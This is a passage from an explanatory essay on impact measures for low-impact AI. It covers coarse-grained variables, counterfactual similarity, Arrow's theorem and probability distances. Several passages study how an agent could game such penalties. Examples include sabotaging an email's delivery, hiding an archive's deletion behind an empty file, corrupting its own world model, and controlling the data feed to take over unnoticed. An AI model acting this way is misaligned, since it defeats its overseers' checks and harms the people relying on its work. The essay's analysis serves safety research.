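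Atoms cause the same problem on a much larger scale. Armstrong and Levinstein call it the fundamental challenge for low impact. Everything an AI does or doesn't do changes where particles end up, and the differences compound with time. In a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong wrote that if a plant in his back garden belonged to a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. Yet it hardly matters if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

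The simplest physical measure counts the variables that an action affects. Arbital objects that everything is physically connected, so even twitching a thumb receives the maximum penalty, and a penalty that is the same for every action can't influence the choice between them. The penalty could still seem to work during training, because an agent with a crude world model may find few connections between its actions and the rest of the world. It would stop working once the agent had learned enough physics to find the others, and by then the agent may be too intelligent to shut down.

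Adding up how far each atom moves is better, because the total at least depends on the size of the effect. But in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences soon grow into large ones. As Arbital points out, anything the agent does will eventually send the air molecules somewhere else, so this measure gives it little reason to avoid steering them to its own advantage, even if that causes a hurricane.

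A measure defined on atoms also needs a world model that contains atoms. Arbital notes that it would return zero as soon as the AI's model contained only quarks. In a model built from quantum fields, a badly chosen measure could instead give every action the maximum value. For the sake of argument, the article assumes a common language for world models that would give sensible distances between outcomes whether the model represents atoms, quarks, fields or chess moves. It notes that even this much is far from trivial. With such a language, developers could observe how the same measure behaves in early, simple versions of the system.

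People's sense of impact can also change with their beliefs about the world. In Naiff and Goel's example, a person who loses their religious faith no longer thinks private blasphemy has grave consequences. Naiff and Goel want an AI's idea of low impact to stay close to the human one as its world model improves, but in 2023 they knew of hardly any research on how to do this.

### Billions of coarse measurements

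Armstrong and Levinstein propose ignoring fine detail, as physicists do all the time. Armstrong's post gives the example of two gases in adjacent compartments. If someone is about to remove the partition, the average pressure helps predict what happens next, but knowing the two separate pressures adds nothing to the prediction. *Coarse-graining* means treating all worlds as equivalent if they agree on quantities such as the average pressure.

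The post suggested a huge number of such quantities, including the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. The 2015 paper adds the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The authors think a superintelligent AI would need millions, if not billions, of these variables.

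The designers first divide each continuous variable into bins, such as intervals of air pressure. All worlds whose variables fall into the same bins form one *cell*. The AI then estimates how probable each cell is if it is switched on and if it is not, and the penalty is the largest change:

R = max over all cells c of |P(c | AI on) − P(c | AI off)|

The cells are necessary because a fully detailed world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Only changes the AI can predict count, as with the voter's breakfast, so a disturbance of next month's air pressure in Dhaka adds nothing to the distance if the AI can't tell whether it will raise or lower the pressure.

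The AI only needs its best estimate of R, so nobody has to measure the billions of variables. The definitions can also be rough. The closing number of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the signal would still sort worlds into cells. Tolerating rough definitions is an advantage over a list of protected things, where every term has to mean exactly what the designers intended.

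Choosing how detailed the variables should be is harder. They have to be detailed enough that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, but coarse enough that merely running the AI disturbs none. The AI's electricity consumption is unsuitable because it shows whether the AI is on. The whole county's consumption is suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

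A very fine grain also weakens the formula. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cells without the AI, and the AI replaces them with 1,000 different ones, also equally likely. No cell's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001, although the two sets of futures share no cells. The post's earlier version adds up the changes over all cells and gives 2, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein say "softer" versions of their maximum could also work, and such a version seems necessary with billions of variables.

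The list is meant to catch the AI before it makes sweeping changes, since an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked. Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become rapidly harder to find as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once and the number of cells grows exponentially. About 270 yes-or-no variables give more cells than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

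That expectation depends on the variables being hard to control together. If the AI learns all of them through one data feed, it only has to control the feed. Armstrong acknowledges that an AI might take over the cosmos while GDP stays the same, or, more plausibly, while the *measurements* of GDP stay the same, and recommends estimating each quantity in many different ways. Naiff and Goel add that the AI computes its impact with its own world model, so it has an incentive to change the model until its impact seems low.

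The list includes the rotation of Io, which few people care about. Naiff and Goel defend such features with the example of the moon. People would regard its disappearance as a huge impact because of the consequences for things they do care about. Naiff and Goel allow a feature as a stand-in if a large change in it implies a large change in something that matters. But that condition only prevents false alarms. Safety requires that every disaster change at least one feature on the list. A world takeover might well do so, since it needs energy, money and materials, but the loss of one research archive would not change the air pressure, the stock exchange or Io's rotation.

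Coarse features don't remove the problem of chaos either. Lindner and colleagues point out that small disturbances can also change coarse features, such as the local weather. If ordinary actions such as moving about change these features, an agent heavily penalized for changing them does nothing. A penalty low enough to let the agent act may not deter it from real damage, because the measure can't distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues also doubt that designers can keep control of how coarse the features are, since an advanced system may benefit from changing its features to predict better.

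In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with this penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the effects of chaos and force the world back onto its expected path. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its reward for the task is at most 1, it will never accept a penalty greater than 1, so the designers need a penalty that exceeds 1 for any project like the one Yudkowsky described and stays below the reward for some useful action. The commenter gave the example of an AI in a well-insulated box, penalized only for changes outside the box during the next hour.

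Yudkowsky answered that disturbances would also spread from a sealed box. If they count, doing nothing may also carry a huge penalty, which would give the AI a reason to suppress them. The other commenter replied that they don't count, because the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and moving a few electrons hardly changes what it expects of the world. That seems right for an AI that can't predict the weather far ahead. The commenter also conceded that good physical containment would achieve much the same in the simple case of the box, and that it is unclear what anyone could safely do with such a limited AI.

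### The orbit of the Earth

Naiff and Goel take an objection to natural features from a 2021 post by Armstrong. Suppose the features describe large objects such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies, without regard to what people value. An AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by these features, killing every human is a trivial change compared with the mass displaced.

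Suppose the distance is mass multiplied by how far it moves. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, and all living people together about 4 × 10¹¹ kg, so shifting the Earth by one millimetre counts about 15,000 times as much as carrying every person 1,000 kilometres. Killing people where they stand would hardly count at all, so an agent that minimised this distance would accept everyone's death if that helped correct the Earth's orbit.

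Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact must include information about what matters to people. This makes it less likely that low impact can be defined without human values, but it doesn't show that a designer must specify all of them. Armstrong's list already contains much of this information. If everyone died, the sewage in every city, the GDP of every country and the closing numbers in Shanghai would all change, while the shift in the orbit would affect only a few astronomical variables. A designer can include sewage in the list without deciding whether more of it is good or bad.

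The protection depends on people filling the list with human affairs and on the scale they choose for each item. If the distance is the largest single difference, one orbital feature measured in kilometres could outweigh all the human ones. The designer could use wide bins for the orbits, but over a billion years the deviation would outgrow them. Ending the comparison after one year would exclude that deviation, but it would also miss the harm from a poison that takes twenty years to make people ill. Someone still has to choose the bins and the time limit, unless the system can learn from people's judgements which differences matter.

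## Whether many differences combine into one overall similarity

Philosophers were using the idea of a "closest possible world" to explain *counterfactuals* decades before anyone proposed low-impact AI. A counterfactual is a sentence about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if you had struck the match, it would have lit". A *possible world* is a complete way things could have gone, including past and future. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that the match sentence is true if, among the worlds where you strike the match, it lights in those most similar to ours. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, remarks that philosophers agree unusually widely on accounts of this kind, but he finds structural problems with both "the most" and "similar".

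Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, says that "if A, then C" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C. An agent that seeks the closest acceptable future faces the same kind of problem. The reference future takes the place of the actual world, "the task is done" takes the place of A, and the agent tries to bring about the closest world where A holds.

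Lewis left "similar overall" vague on purpose, because people use it differently in different conversations. One person says that Caesar, as a commander in Korea, would have dropped atom bombs, and another says that he would have relied on catapults. Lewis accepts either statement, though not both together. An agent has to act on one ranking, so its designer has to decide what "similar overall" means.

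### Nixon's button

Kit Fine objected to Lewis's account in 1975 with an example about President Nixon. Even if there never is a nuclear war, it seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world with a nuclear holocaust is very unlike ours, and we can easily imagine a more similar one where Nixon presses the button and some small change prevents the holocaust. Lewis's account then seems to make the claim about Nixon false.

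Lewis replied by describing the candidate worlds in detail. He assumed that the launch system works faultlessly and that the laws of nature are deterministic. Nixon then presses the button only in worlds where the past was different or where some event violates the actual laws. Lewis calls such a violation a miracle.

| World | What happens | Miracles | Exact match with the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
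| War | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button and the rockets launch | one small | until just before he presses |
| Different past | Nixon presses the button because earlier events were different | none | never |
| Lost signal | Nixon presses the button, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | two small | until just before he presses |
| Cover-up | The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of what Nixon did | one small, one enormous | until just before he presses, and again soon afterwards |

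Fine's objection relies on something like the lost-signal world. It stays close to ours for a while but never matches it exactly again. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warmer, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. Lewis ranks the respects of similarity in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread miracles.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
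3. Avoid even small miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters of great concern to people.

The first step rules out the cover-up world, and the second rules out the world with a different past. The war and lost-signal worlds match ours exactly over the same period, so the choice between them depends on the third step. The war world needs one small miracle instead of two, so it is closer, and Fine's sentence is true after all.

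Lewis started from counterfactuals he was sure were true and looked for a ranking that agreed with them. He didn't claim that people would call the war world similar to ours. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, cites Adam Elga and Barry Loewer for the criticism that the ranking still doesn't give the right results.

Lewis's ranking would be a disastrous distance measure for a low-impact agent, because it places nuclear war closer to peace than a failed launch is. It is better suited to predicting what follows from an action. A world model has to make such predictions, and so does anyone who works out the reference future, because "what would have happened if the system had done nothing" is itself a counterfactual. To choose between futures, the agent needs something closer to the everyday sense of similarity, in which war is very far from peace. But then it may prefer the kind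 of small failure that Fine described.

### Why an agent might prefer a small failure

Suppose a department tells an agent to email 5,000 students about a new exam date, and the task counts as done once the message is sent. In the reference future, nobody receives a message. If the distance is the number of students who act differently, the closest acceptable future is one where the message is sent but the mail server loses it.

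An agent that could choose directly among futures would pick this one, however improbable. Averaging over the possible results of each policy removes part of the problem. If the server loses one mailing in a thousand and every student would act on the notice, sending it has an expected distance of 0.999 × 5,000 = 4,995, so the small chance of a loss hardly matters. But the agent may be able to make a loss likely by sending the notice just before a restart, when the server loses nine mailings out of ten. The expected distance then falls to 0.1 × 5,000 = 500.

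This resembles offsetting, except that the agent prevents the wanted consequences instead of undoing them. The department could count the task as done only when the students have read the message. The closest acceptable future would then be one where they read it and a calendar fault deletes the new date before they act on it.

Improbable events could count against a future, as miracles do in Lewis's ranking. This would help only if the agent used the probability the failure would have had without its interference. Once the agent has chosen the moment just before a restart, the loss of the message is no longer improbable.

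### The newspaper on the air duct

Researchers writing planning programs ran into a similar difficulty in the 1980s. A program that predicts the result of a robot's action has to work out which facts stay the same. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. Lindner and colleagues connect it to side effects, because a designer also has to specify what should stay the same.

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith take the result of an action to be the nearest possible world in which the action's direct consequences hold. They credit Lewis with the notion of possible worlds. Their program has a list of facts about the current situation and some protected general rules. It adds the consequences of the action and keeps as many of the old facts as it can without a contradiction. If there are several ways to do this, there are several nearest worlds.

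One of their examples is a room with two air ducts in the floor, which becomes stuffy if objects block both. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) discusses a version in which a newspaper lies on the second duct and a robot puts the television on the first. The program can't keep both "the newspaper is on the second duct" and "the room is not stuffy". It can either let the room become stuffy or keep the air fresh by having the newspaper fly off the duct by itself.

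Winslett considers both predictions reasonable, because the program has no information about how strongly the ducts blow. The objection is that the predictions depend on how someone wrote down the facts. If "the room is not stuffy" is missing from the list, it still follows from the other facts, but the program no longer tries to preserve it. The program then no longer predicts the flying newspaper, although the room is the same.

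Winslett's remedy compares complete states of the room instead of lists of facts. A result counts as a least change if no other permitted result alters only some of the same facts. The wording of the facts then makes no difference, but the method allows more strange movements. Suppose the television is on the first duct, a bird cage is on the second, and the newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. When the robot takes the television off the first duct, the method allows six results. In the obvious one, nothing else moves, the duct opens and the air improves. In another, the newspaper flies onto the first duct. The newspaper's position changes, but the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy, so neither result alters only some of the facts that the other alters.

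To get only the obvious result, Winslett has the program prioritize avoiding changes of location over avoiding changes in the ducts and the air. Like Lewis, Winslett ranks kinds of difference, and this ranking comes from knowledge of how rooms behave.

When a program only predicts, a future in which a newspaper moves by itself is just a bad prediction. But an agent that chooses the closest future can move the newspaper. If it is told to take the television off the duct and change as little else as possible, it might cover the duct with the newspaper to keep the air as stale as before.

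### A cycle with three futures

Lewis and Winslett both put some respects of similarity ahead of others. Morreau argues that without a dominant respect, there is no good way to combine similarities and differences into an overall comparison.

Two futures are easy to compare when one is at least as close to the reference future as the other in every respect. Most pairs aren't like that, and a designer can't always settle them by majority, calling one future closer if it is closer in most respects. Morreau shows how this rule fails with an example modelled on Condorcet's paradox of voting. The same failure can happen on the department's server. Suppose three plans free the required space, and the reference future has no missing files, no spending and no downtime.

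| Future | Files missing | Dollars spent | Minutes of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Z | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose three futures, X, Y and Z, differ from the typical one in files, downtime and money. X is closer to it than Y in files and downtime, Y is closer than Z in files and money, and Z is closer than X in money and downtime. If being closer in two of the three respects makes a future closer overall, then each future is closer than one of the others and farther than the other, so none is the closest. An agent that compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third will always choose the third.

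Majority voting is only one method. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about all methods of turning several people's rankings into a single one. Morreau, and independently Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, apply it to similarity by treating each respect as a voter who ranks the worlds by closeness. Kroedel and Huber list four requirements, which for futures amount to these:

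- **Agreement:** a future that is closer in every respect is closer overall.
- **Independence:** which of two futures is closer overall depends only on how those two rank against each other in each respect.
- **Generality:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **No dictator:** no single respect always overrules the others.

If there are at least three futures, no method that produces a consistent overall ranking can meet all four conditions. Morreau's proof moves one future, b, up the rankings. It starts as the farthest in every respect, so by agreement it is also the farthest overall. It then becomes the closest in the first respect, then in the second as well, and so on, until it is the closest in every respect and therefore the closest overall.

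On the way, b is never in the middle of the overall ranking. Suppose it were, with a ahead of it and c behind. Since b is at the top or bottom in each respect, c can move ahead of a in every respect without passing b. By independence, a is still ahead of b overall and b is still ahead of c, so a is ahead of c. But c is now closer than a in every respect, which contradicts agreement. So b moves from last place to first overall when a single respect changes.

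That respect is the dictator. Suppose g and h are any two futures, with g closer in that respect. Place b between them in that respect, at the top in the respects that changed earlier, and at the bottom in those that changed later. Then b compares with h as it did after the jump, so b is at least as close as h overall. And b compares with g as it did before the jump, so g is at least as close as b overall. So g is at least as close as h overall, however the two compare in the other respects.

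The number of missing files could be a dictator on the server. A plan that saves one more cache file than another plan would then never count as farther from the reference, even if it cost a million dollars more. Kroedel and Huber compare this to judging that a man resembles Caesar more than Pompey does just because his nose is more like Caesar's.

A designer might try to avoid the theorem by giving up generality, since some respects constrain one another. For example, if no files are missing, no gigabytes can be missing either. Kroedel and Huber answer that the theorem still applies if some set of the relevant respects can vary independently. Files, money and downtime on the server are probably independent enough.

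### Rates of exchange

Kroedel and Huber themselves propose using numbers instead of rankings. In their example, a department hires on publications alone. Alice has one book and 40 articles, Brenda has no book and 40 articles, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. The department hires Alice. If she had declined, it would have chosen Brenda, whose list is closer to Alice's. Now suppose Alice and Brenda have only two articles each. Charlotte's list is then the closer one, although the ranking in each respect is the same as before, with Charlotte closer to Alice in books and Brenda closer in articles.

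So the rankings omit the size of the differences, which matters. Kroedel and Huber give each world a number for its distance from the actual world in each respect and combine these numbers in a weighted sum, like the one for listed features. If an article counts as 1 and a book as anything from 3 to 39, the sum gives the right order in both cases. The weighted sum also satisfies numerical versions of all four requirements.

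Morreau had already argued that using numbers is not enough to avoid the theorem. He assumes that similarity, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural unit or zero. If the unit for each respect can be rescaled separately, a gap of 5 files and a gap of 5,000 files can represent the same difference. For any two futures, only the direction of each difference is then meaningful, so the theorem still applies.

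Kroedel and Huber therefore disagree with Morreau about what information is available to combine. They drop the assumption that only rankings go into the comparison, while Morreau keeps the requirements and no longer assumes that a useful overall similarity exists.

Half of Morreau's assumption looks wrong for distances from a reference future. These distances have a natural zero, because a future can match the reference exactly in some respect, as X does in missing files. The choice of unit remains open. A designer could avoid it by multiplying the differences instead of adding them, since a change of unit would then multiply every future's total by the same factor. But X, Y and Z each match the reference in one respect, so all three would have a distance of zero.

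An ordinary sum needs *rates of exchange*, such as how many dollars count as much as one missing file. Morreau doubts that these rates exist. Suppose that one person resembles you more than another does and then gains a little weight. Morreau finds it hard to believe that there is an answer to how much closer to yours this person's temperature must become to restore the original comparison. Kroedel and Huber think that the rate is merely vague. If someone heavier and much hotter than you gains one kilogram, they would have to cool "only a little" to be as similar to you as before, but "vastly" if they gain a hundred. These cases are clear and some between them are not, which is typical of vague words such as "bald".

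Kroedel and Huber's answer seems good enough for building a machine. Nearly everyone in the department would agree that losing the archive is worse than spending one dollar and that a million dollars is too much to spend on one cache file. Morreau also allows that people may sometimes invent rates to suit themselves. For example, enthusiasts who rebuild a famous racing car from salvaged parts can decide how many original parts make it authentic. He objects to using invented rates to decide matters of fact, such as whether a match would have lit. A low-impact agent needs a workable rule, so its designer may stipulate the rates. The theorem doesn't prevent the designer from writing down a distance over futures, but the designer can't get the rates from a list of rankings.

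### How people judge similarity

A designer could ask people how to weigh the differences. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason for caution in a 1972 essay, which Morreau takes up. Judging similarity requires selecting the relevant properties and weighing their importance, which changes with context. Lewis agrees that similarity shifts with context, and adds that some respects count for nothing, such as the ratio of vowels to consonants when someone compares Wittgenstein's writings with Heidegger's. But Lewis only has to explain what people mean in a given conversation, while a low-impact agent may apply its weights in situations that nobody considered when setting them. For example, an hour of downtime matters little in August but a great deal during an online exam.

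The direction of the comparison can matter too. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. An ordinary mathematical distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce these judgements.

An agent with a fixed reference future needs only the distance from each candidate to that reference, so asymmetry does not prevent it from finding the closest candidate. Asymmetry does affect how a designer should collect the judgements, because "How different is this future from a normal day?" may get a different answer than "How different is a normal day from this future?", and mixing the two would corrupt the data. Asymmetry can also be useful, because it allows losing the archive to count as a serious departure and gaining an extra copy to count as hardly any departure at all.

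### Whether a distance needs human values

If people have to supply the weights, a distance probably can't be free of human values. In Arbital's examples, a good measure would have to count the lower hospital incomes and larger world population that result from a cure for cancer as small effects, and the nuclear plant's release of radioactivity as a large one. But the cure could easily be the larger change when measured in dollars or in the number of people affected. According to the article, sorting such cases without bringing in values seems difficult but might still be possible.

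Lindner and colleagues argue that the deviation measures available in 2021 still needed a notion of value. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its output, less a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 10 tonnes of poison and another releases 30 tonnes of oxygen for the same output, the system chooses the poison because it weighs less. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a large penalty stops the plant and the system still chooses the poison under a smaller one.

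The example is weaker than it seems because mass is a poor measure of change, as it was for the Earth's orbit. If the measure also included later effects, 10 tonnes of poison would change a river full of fish far more than 30 tonnes of oxygen would change the air. The fish deaths, like the sewage in Armstrong's list, can count as a change without anyone judging whether they are bad. But the measure would still need a world model that predicts the deaths, and someone would still have to decide to count fish.

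Lindner and colleagues also want the measure to recognise good side effects. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage this. A distance does need values to recognise good side effects, because the size of a change does not show whether it is welcome. But a designer who wants low impact has already accepted losing some unexpected benefits in order to have fewer unexpected disasters.

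In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna recounts a harder case, which she credits to Armstrong. An agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but the loss is serious if it is special water that matters to someone. The physical event is nearly the same in both cases, so the measure can treat them differently only if it takes some account of people's preferences.

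A designer could try to avoid this by measuring the owner's reaction, which is an event in the world like any other, but that works only if the owner finds out about the loss. An agent could reduce its measured impact by refilling the bucket from the tap. On the server, it could delete the archive and leave an empty file with the same name, which might go unnoticed for years. So the measure has to count the loss itself, and someone has to specify that this water or this file is special.

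Krakovna concedes that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. Human preferences can enter through the features that describe the world or through the weights on different options. Lewis's ranking supports her view, though he designed it for another purpose. It compares worlds only by miracles and exact matches, so it needs almost no information about what people care about, and it ranks a world with nuclear war as the closest.

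Krakovna doesn't think the measure has to be free of values, however. She suggests that even if it has to include human preferences, a separate penalty for impact may be easier to interpret than a system taught all those preferences at once, though she says she is not very certain of this. Suppose the server agent gives plan B, which deletes the archive, a single score of 8 out of 10. The administrator can't tell whether the agent detected that the archive has no other copy. If the agent instead reports a task score of 10 and an impact penalty of 2, and lists one lost file with no copy, the administrator can see that it detected the loss but gave it far too little weight.

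This advantage depends on how the designer obtains the two parts. If the system learns both from people's approval of whole plans, the division between them is arbitrary. A task score of 10 with a penalty of 2 gives the same total as a task score of 9 with a penalty of 1, so approval of the plan can't show which penalty is right. People would have to judge the size of the changes separately, without being told what the task was. The features must also be ones people can understand. An administrator can check "one file without a copy", but can hardly check a penalty spread over ten thousand unnamed quantities inside a neural network.

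## Distance between probability distributions over futures

Even if people supply a good distance between single futures, the designer must still decide how to compare two policies, because a world model predicts many possible futures for each. The agent can draw one future from each of the two predictions, measure the distance between them, and average over many such draws. Or it can compare the probabilities that the two predictions assign to the same futures.

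The expected distance between futures and the distance between their probability distributions can give different results, even for a fair coin. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow whatever the agent does, and let d be 1 if two futures have different results and 0 if they have the same one. Two independent tosses differ half the time, so an agent that does nothing has an expected distance of 0.5 from the future in which it does nothing. The two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0. If the agent swaps the coin for one with two heads, the expected distance is still 0.5, because the ordinary coin lands tails half the time, so this measure counts no added impact from rigging the coin. Comparing the distributions does reveal the change, because the probability of heads rises from 50 to 100 percent.

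Arbital's formula, E[d(o(π), o(π₀))], doesn't specify how to pair the futures. The agent could assume that everything outside its influence happens the same way in both, instead of drawing them independently. The coin then lands the same way in both futures if the agent leaves it alone, so doing nothing has a distance of 0 and rigging the coin has a distance of 0.5. But this only works if the agent's other actions don't affect the toss. If its slightest movement changes how the coin lands, the two tosses are effectively independent again.

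### Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

Let P be the distribution over outcomes if the agent carries out its plan and Q the reference distribution. *Total variation* is half the sum of all the changes in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, summed over all outcomes c

If a plan lowers the chance that tonight's simulation finishes from 90 to 70 percent, it raises the chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This equals the largest change in the probability of any event, which here is 20 percentage points.

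Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the two distributions have no outcome in common. Suppose a server room will certainly be at 20 degrees if the agent does nothing. A plan that makes it 21 degrees has a total variation of 1 from doing nothing, and so does a plan that makes it 80 degrees and destroys the machines.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* depends on the ratios between probabilities:

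KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c))

If the agent changes a coin from 50 percent heads to 60, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020. KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation to rare events because it uses ratios of probabilities. Raising the chance of a fire from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.006, about the same as moving a fair coin to 55 percent heads. The total variation is 0.001 for the fire and 0.05 for the coin.

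KL is infinite if any outcome has some probability under the plan but none under the reference, however improbable or harmless that outcome is. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore reject it for comparing complete descriptions of the world, because a running AI is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other. They suggest bounded alternatives but leave open whether any of them would work. The problem is much less serious when developers use KL to compare a model's choices of action, because the model usually gives every available action some probability.

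The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest expected distance that any pairing of the futures can achieve:

W(P, Q) = min E[d(x, y)], over all ways of pairing futures x from P with futures y from Q

The Wasserstein distance is like the least work needed to turn one pile of sand into another. For two fair coins, pairing heads with heads and tails with tails gives a distance of 0. In the server room, where the reference is 20 degrees, the distance is 1 for the plan that leads to 21 degrees and 60 for the plan that leads to 80. If the reference is instead an even chance of 20 or 22 degrees and the plan gives an even chance of 21 or 23, the best pairing matches 20 with 21 and 22 with 23, for a distance of 1.

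On the department's server, the three measures lead to different choices. Suppose that under the reference, it is certain that no files are missing after a month. As before, plan A deletes the caches, with a 1 percent chance that they never rebuild, and plan B deletes the irreplaceable archive. A new plan, E, runs a clean-up script that has a 0.1 percent chance of wiping all two million files.

| Plan | Files missing after a month | TV | KL(plan‖reference) | KL(reference‖plan) | Wasserstein, in files |
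|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete caches | 40,000 with 1% probability | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 | 400 |
| B: delete archive | 1 for certain | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| E: risky script | 2,000,000 with 0.1% probability | 0.001 | infinite | 0.001 | 2,000 |

Total variation favours plan E because it measures how likely a loss is but not how large. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong's 2013 follow-up to the 2012 post on reduced impact, similarly objected that measures based on overlap can be low for a plan with a small probability of a huge impact. KL in one direction cannot distinguish the plans, and in the other it also favours plan E.

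The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of a loss, but it makes plan B the closest because the distance between futures is based on the file count. If the designer decides that losing the archive is as bad as losing a million cache files, plan A becomes the closest. So the Wasserstein distance distinguishes small departures from large ones only if someone has already defined a sensible distance between individual futures. If that distance is 0 for identical futures and 1 for all others, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

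### What "local" means for small changes

For small changes in probability, KL has a simple approximation. If ΔP(c) is the change in the probability of outcome c, then

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ ΔP(c)² / Q(c)

For a fair coin whose chance of heads changes by δ, this approximation gives 2δ². A change of 10 percentage points gives 0.0200, while the exact value is 0.0201, and a change of 1 point gives a hundredth of that. For a change of 40 points, the approximation gives 0.32 and the exact value is 0.37. More generally, if one adjustable quantity θ determines the probabilities, a small change δ in θ gives ½F(θ)δ², where F(θ) is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how quickly the probabilities change with θ.

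This gives local distance an exact meaning. Near the reference, KL is almost the same in both directions, and its square root behaves like an ordinary length. The approximation is reliable while each outcome's probability changes by only a small fraction of its value. For the fire, whose probability rose a thousandfold, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.006, an overestimate that errs on the side of caution.

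The approximation also doesn't require anyone to choose weights, because it divides each squared change in probability by the outcome's probability in the reference. Nikolai Chentsov proved that, apart from a constant factor, Fisher information gives the only smooth local measure that stays the same when an irrelevant coin toss splits each outcome in two. Duplicate variables don't change KL itself either, so if a list includes both the department's spending and its balance, and one determines the other, the 60 dollars for a disk no longer count twice.

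These weights reflect how unusual a change is. Suppose the caches are missing on one ordinary night in 20, and the archive on one in 10,000. A plan that makes the caches certain to be missing has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 20, or about 3.0. For the archive, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, so the agent deletes the caches without being told that the archive is valuable. But the agent would be just as reluctant to create a file with a harmless name that appears on the server only one night in 10,000.

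The result still depends on how the designer describes the future. If the designer records only the total number of files, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 5,000, removing one file gives a KL divergence of ½ × (1/5,000)², or 0.00000002. The archive is then as easy to sacrifice as it was when the designer divided each feature by its usual variation. Fisher information measures how easily an observer could detect a change, not how much the change matters.

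### Armstrong's comparison with and without the system

*The mathematics of reduced impact* starts with the example of playing chess against the computer Deep Blue. A person can't predict the moves, but they know they will lose. Similarly, when people face a superintelligent AI, its goal is the most important fact about the future. By contrast, Armstrong argues, if an AI has low impact, knowing its goal, or even that it exists, should make little difference to anyone's predictions.

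In the post's set-up, a "master" AI's only action is to write the program for a "disciple" AI that will do the work. A random event X then either lets the program through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). The master predicts the future for both cases, and its penalty is the difference between the predictions. If the master compares complete worlds, the total variation distance between the predictions is close to 1 even if the disciple makes one paperclip and stops.

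Besides grouping similar worlds into cells, Armstrong considered comparing only the shapes of the distributions, such as their variance and number of peaks, without matching up worlds. But if Alice has a 51 percent chance of winning an election and Bob has 49 percent, an AI that swaps their chances leaves the shape unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution that is formally similar but describes a world optimised for the AI's own goal.

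Another suggestion was to measure how much extra information it takes to describe the prediction with the disciple, given the prediction without it. Armstrong objected to this too, because the shortest description of a transformed world might be the master's source code followed by "X = 1", so a universe full of paperclips could count as a small change.

Armstrong's last idea in the post is to penalize the master if the disciple's existence changes the relative importance of knowing different facts. In an ordinary year, knowing the name of the next US president matters more than knowing that a very complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. For an AI that plans to take over within the year, the second fact presumably matters more. Under the penalty, such an AI would have to use only facts that were going to matter anyway, and in the right proportions. Armstrong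 thought this idea was potentially very powerful but had no clear way to measure importance.

Armstrong and Levinstein later gave a formula for a related idea. They take a large set of functions u, each of which scores futures by some standard, and ask how much knowing that the AI is on changes the expected score:

R = max |E(u | AI on, S) − E(u | AI off, S)|, over all u in the set and all selections S of other facts

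This closely resembles the standard distances. Without the extra facts S, R is the total variation distance if the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1. It is the Wasserstein distance if the set contains every function whose values at any two futures differ by at most the distance between those futures. So the choice of functions determines the distance. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a superintelligent AI could pick a set likely to contain everything people might care about, and add other functions as a precaution. A designer would have to trust the AI to know what people care about, but wouldn't have to trust it to weigh those things correctly.

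### Whether anyone could tell that the system had been on

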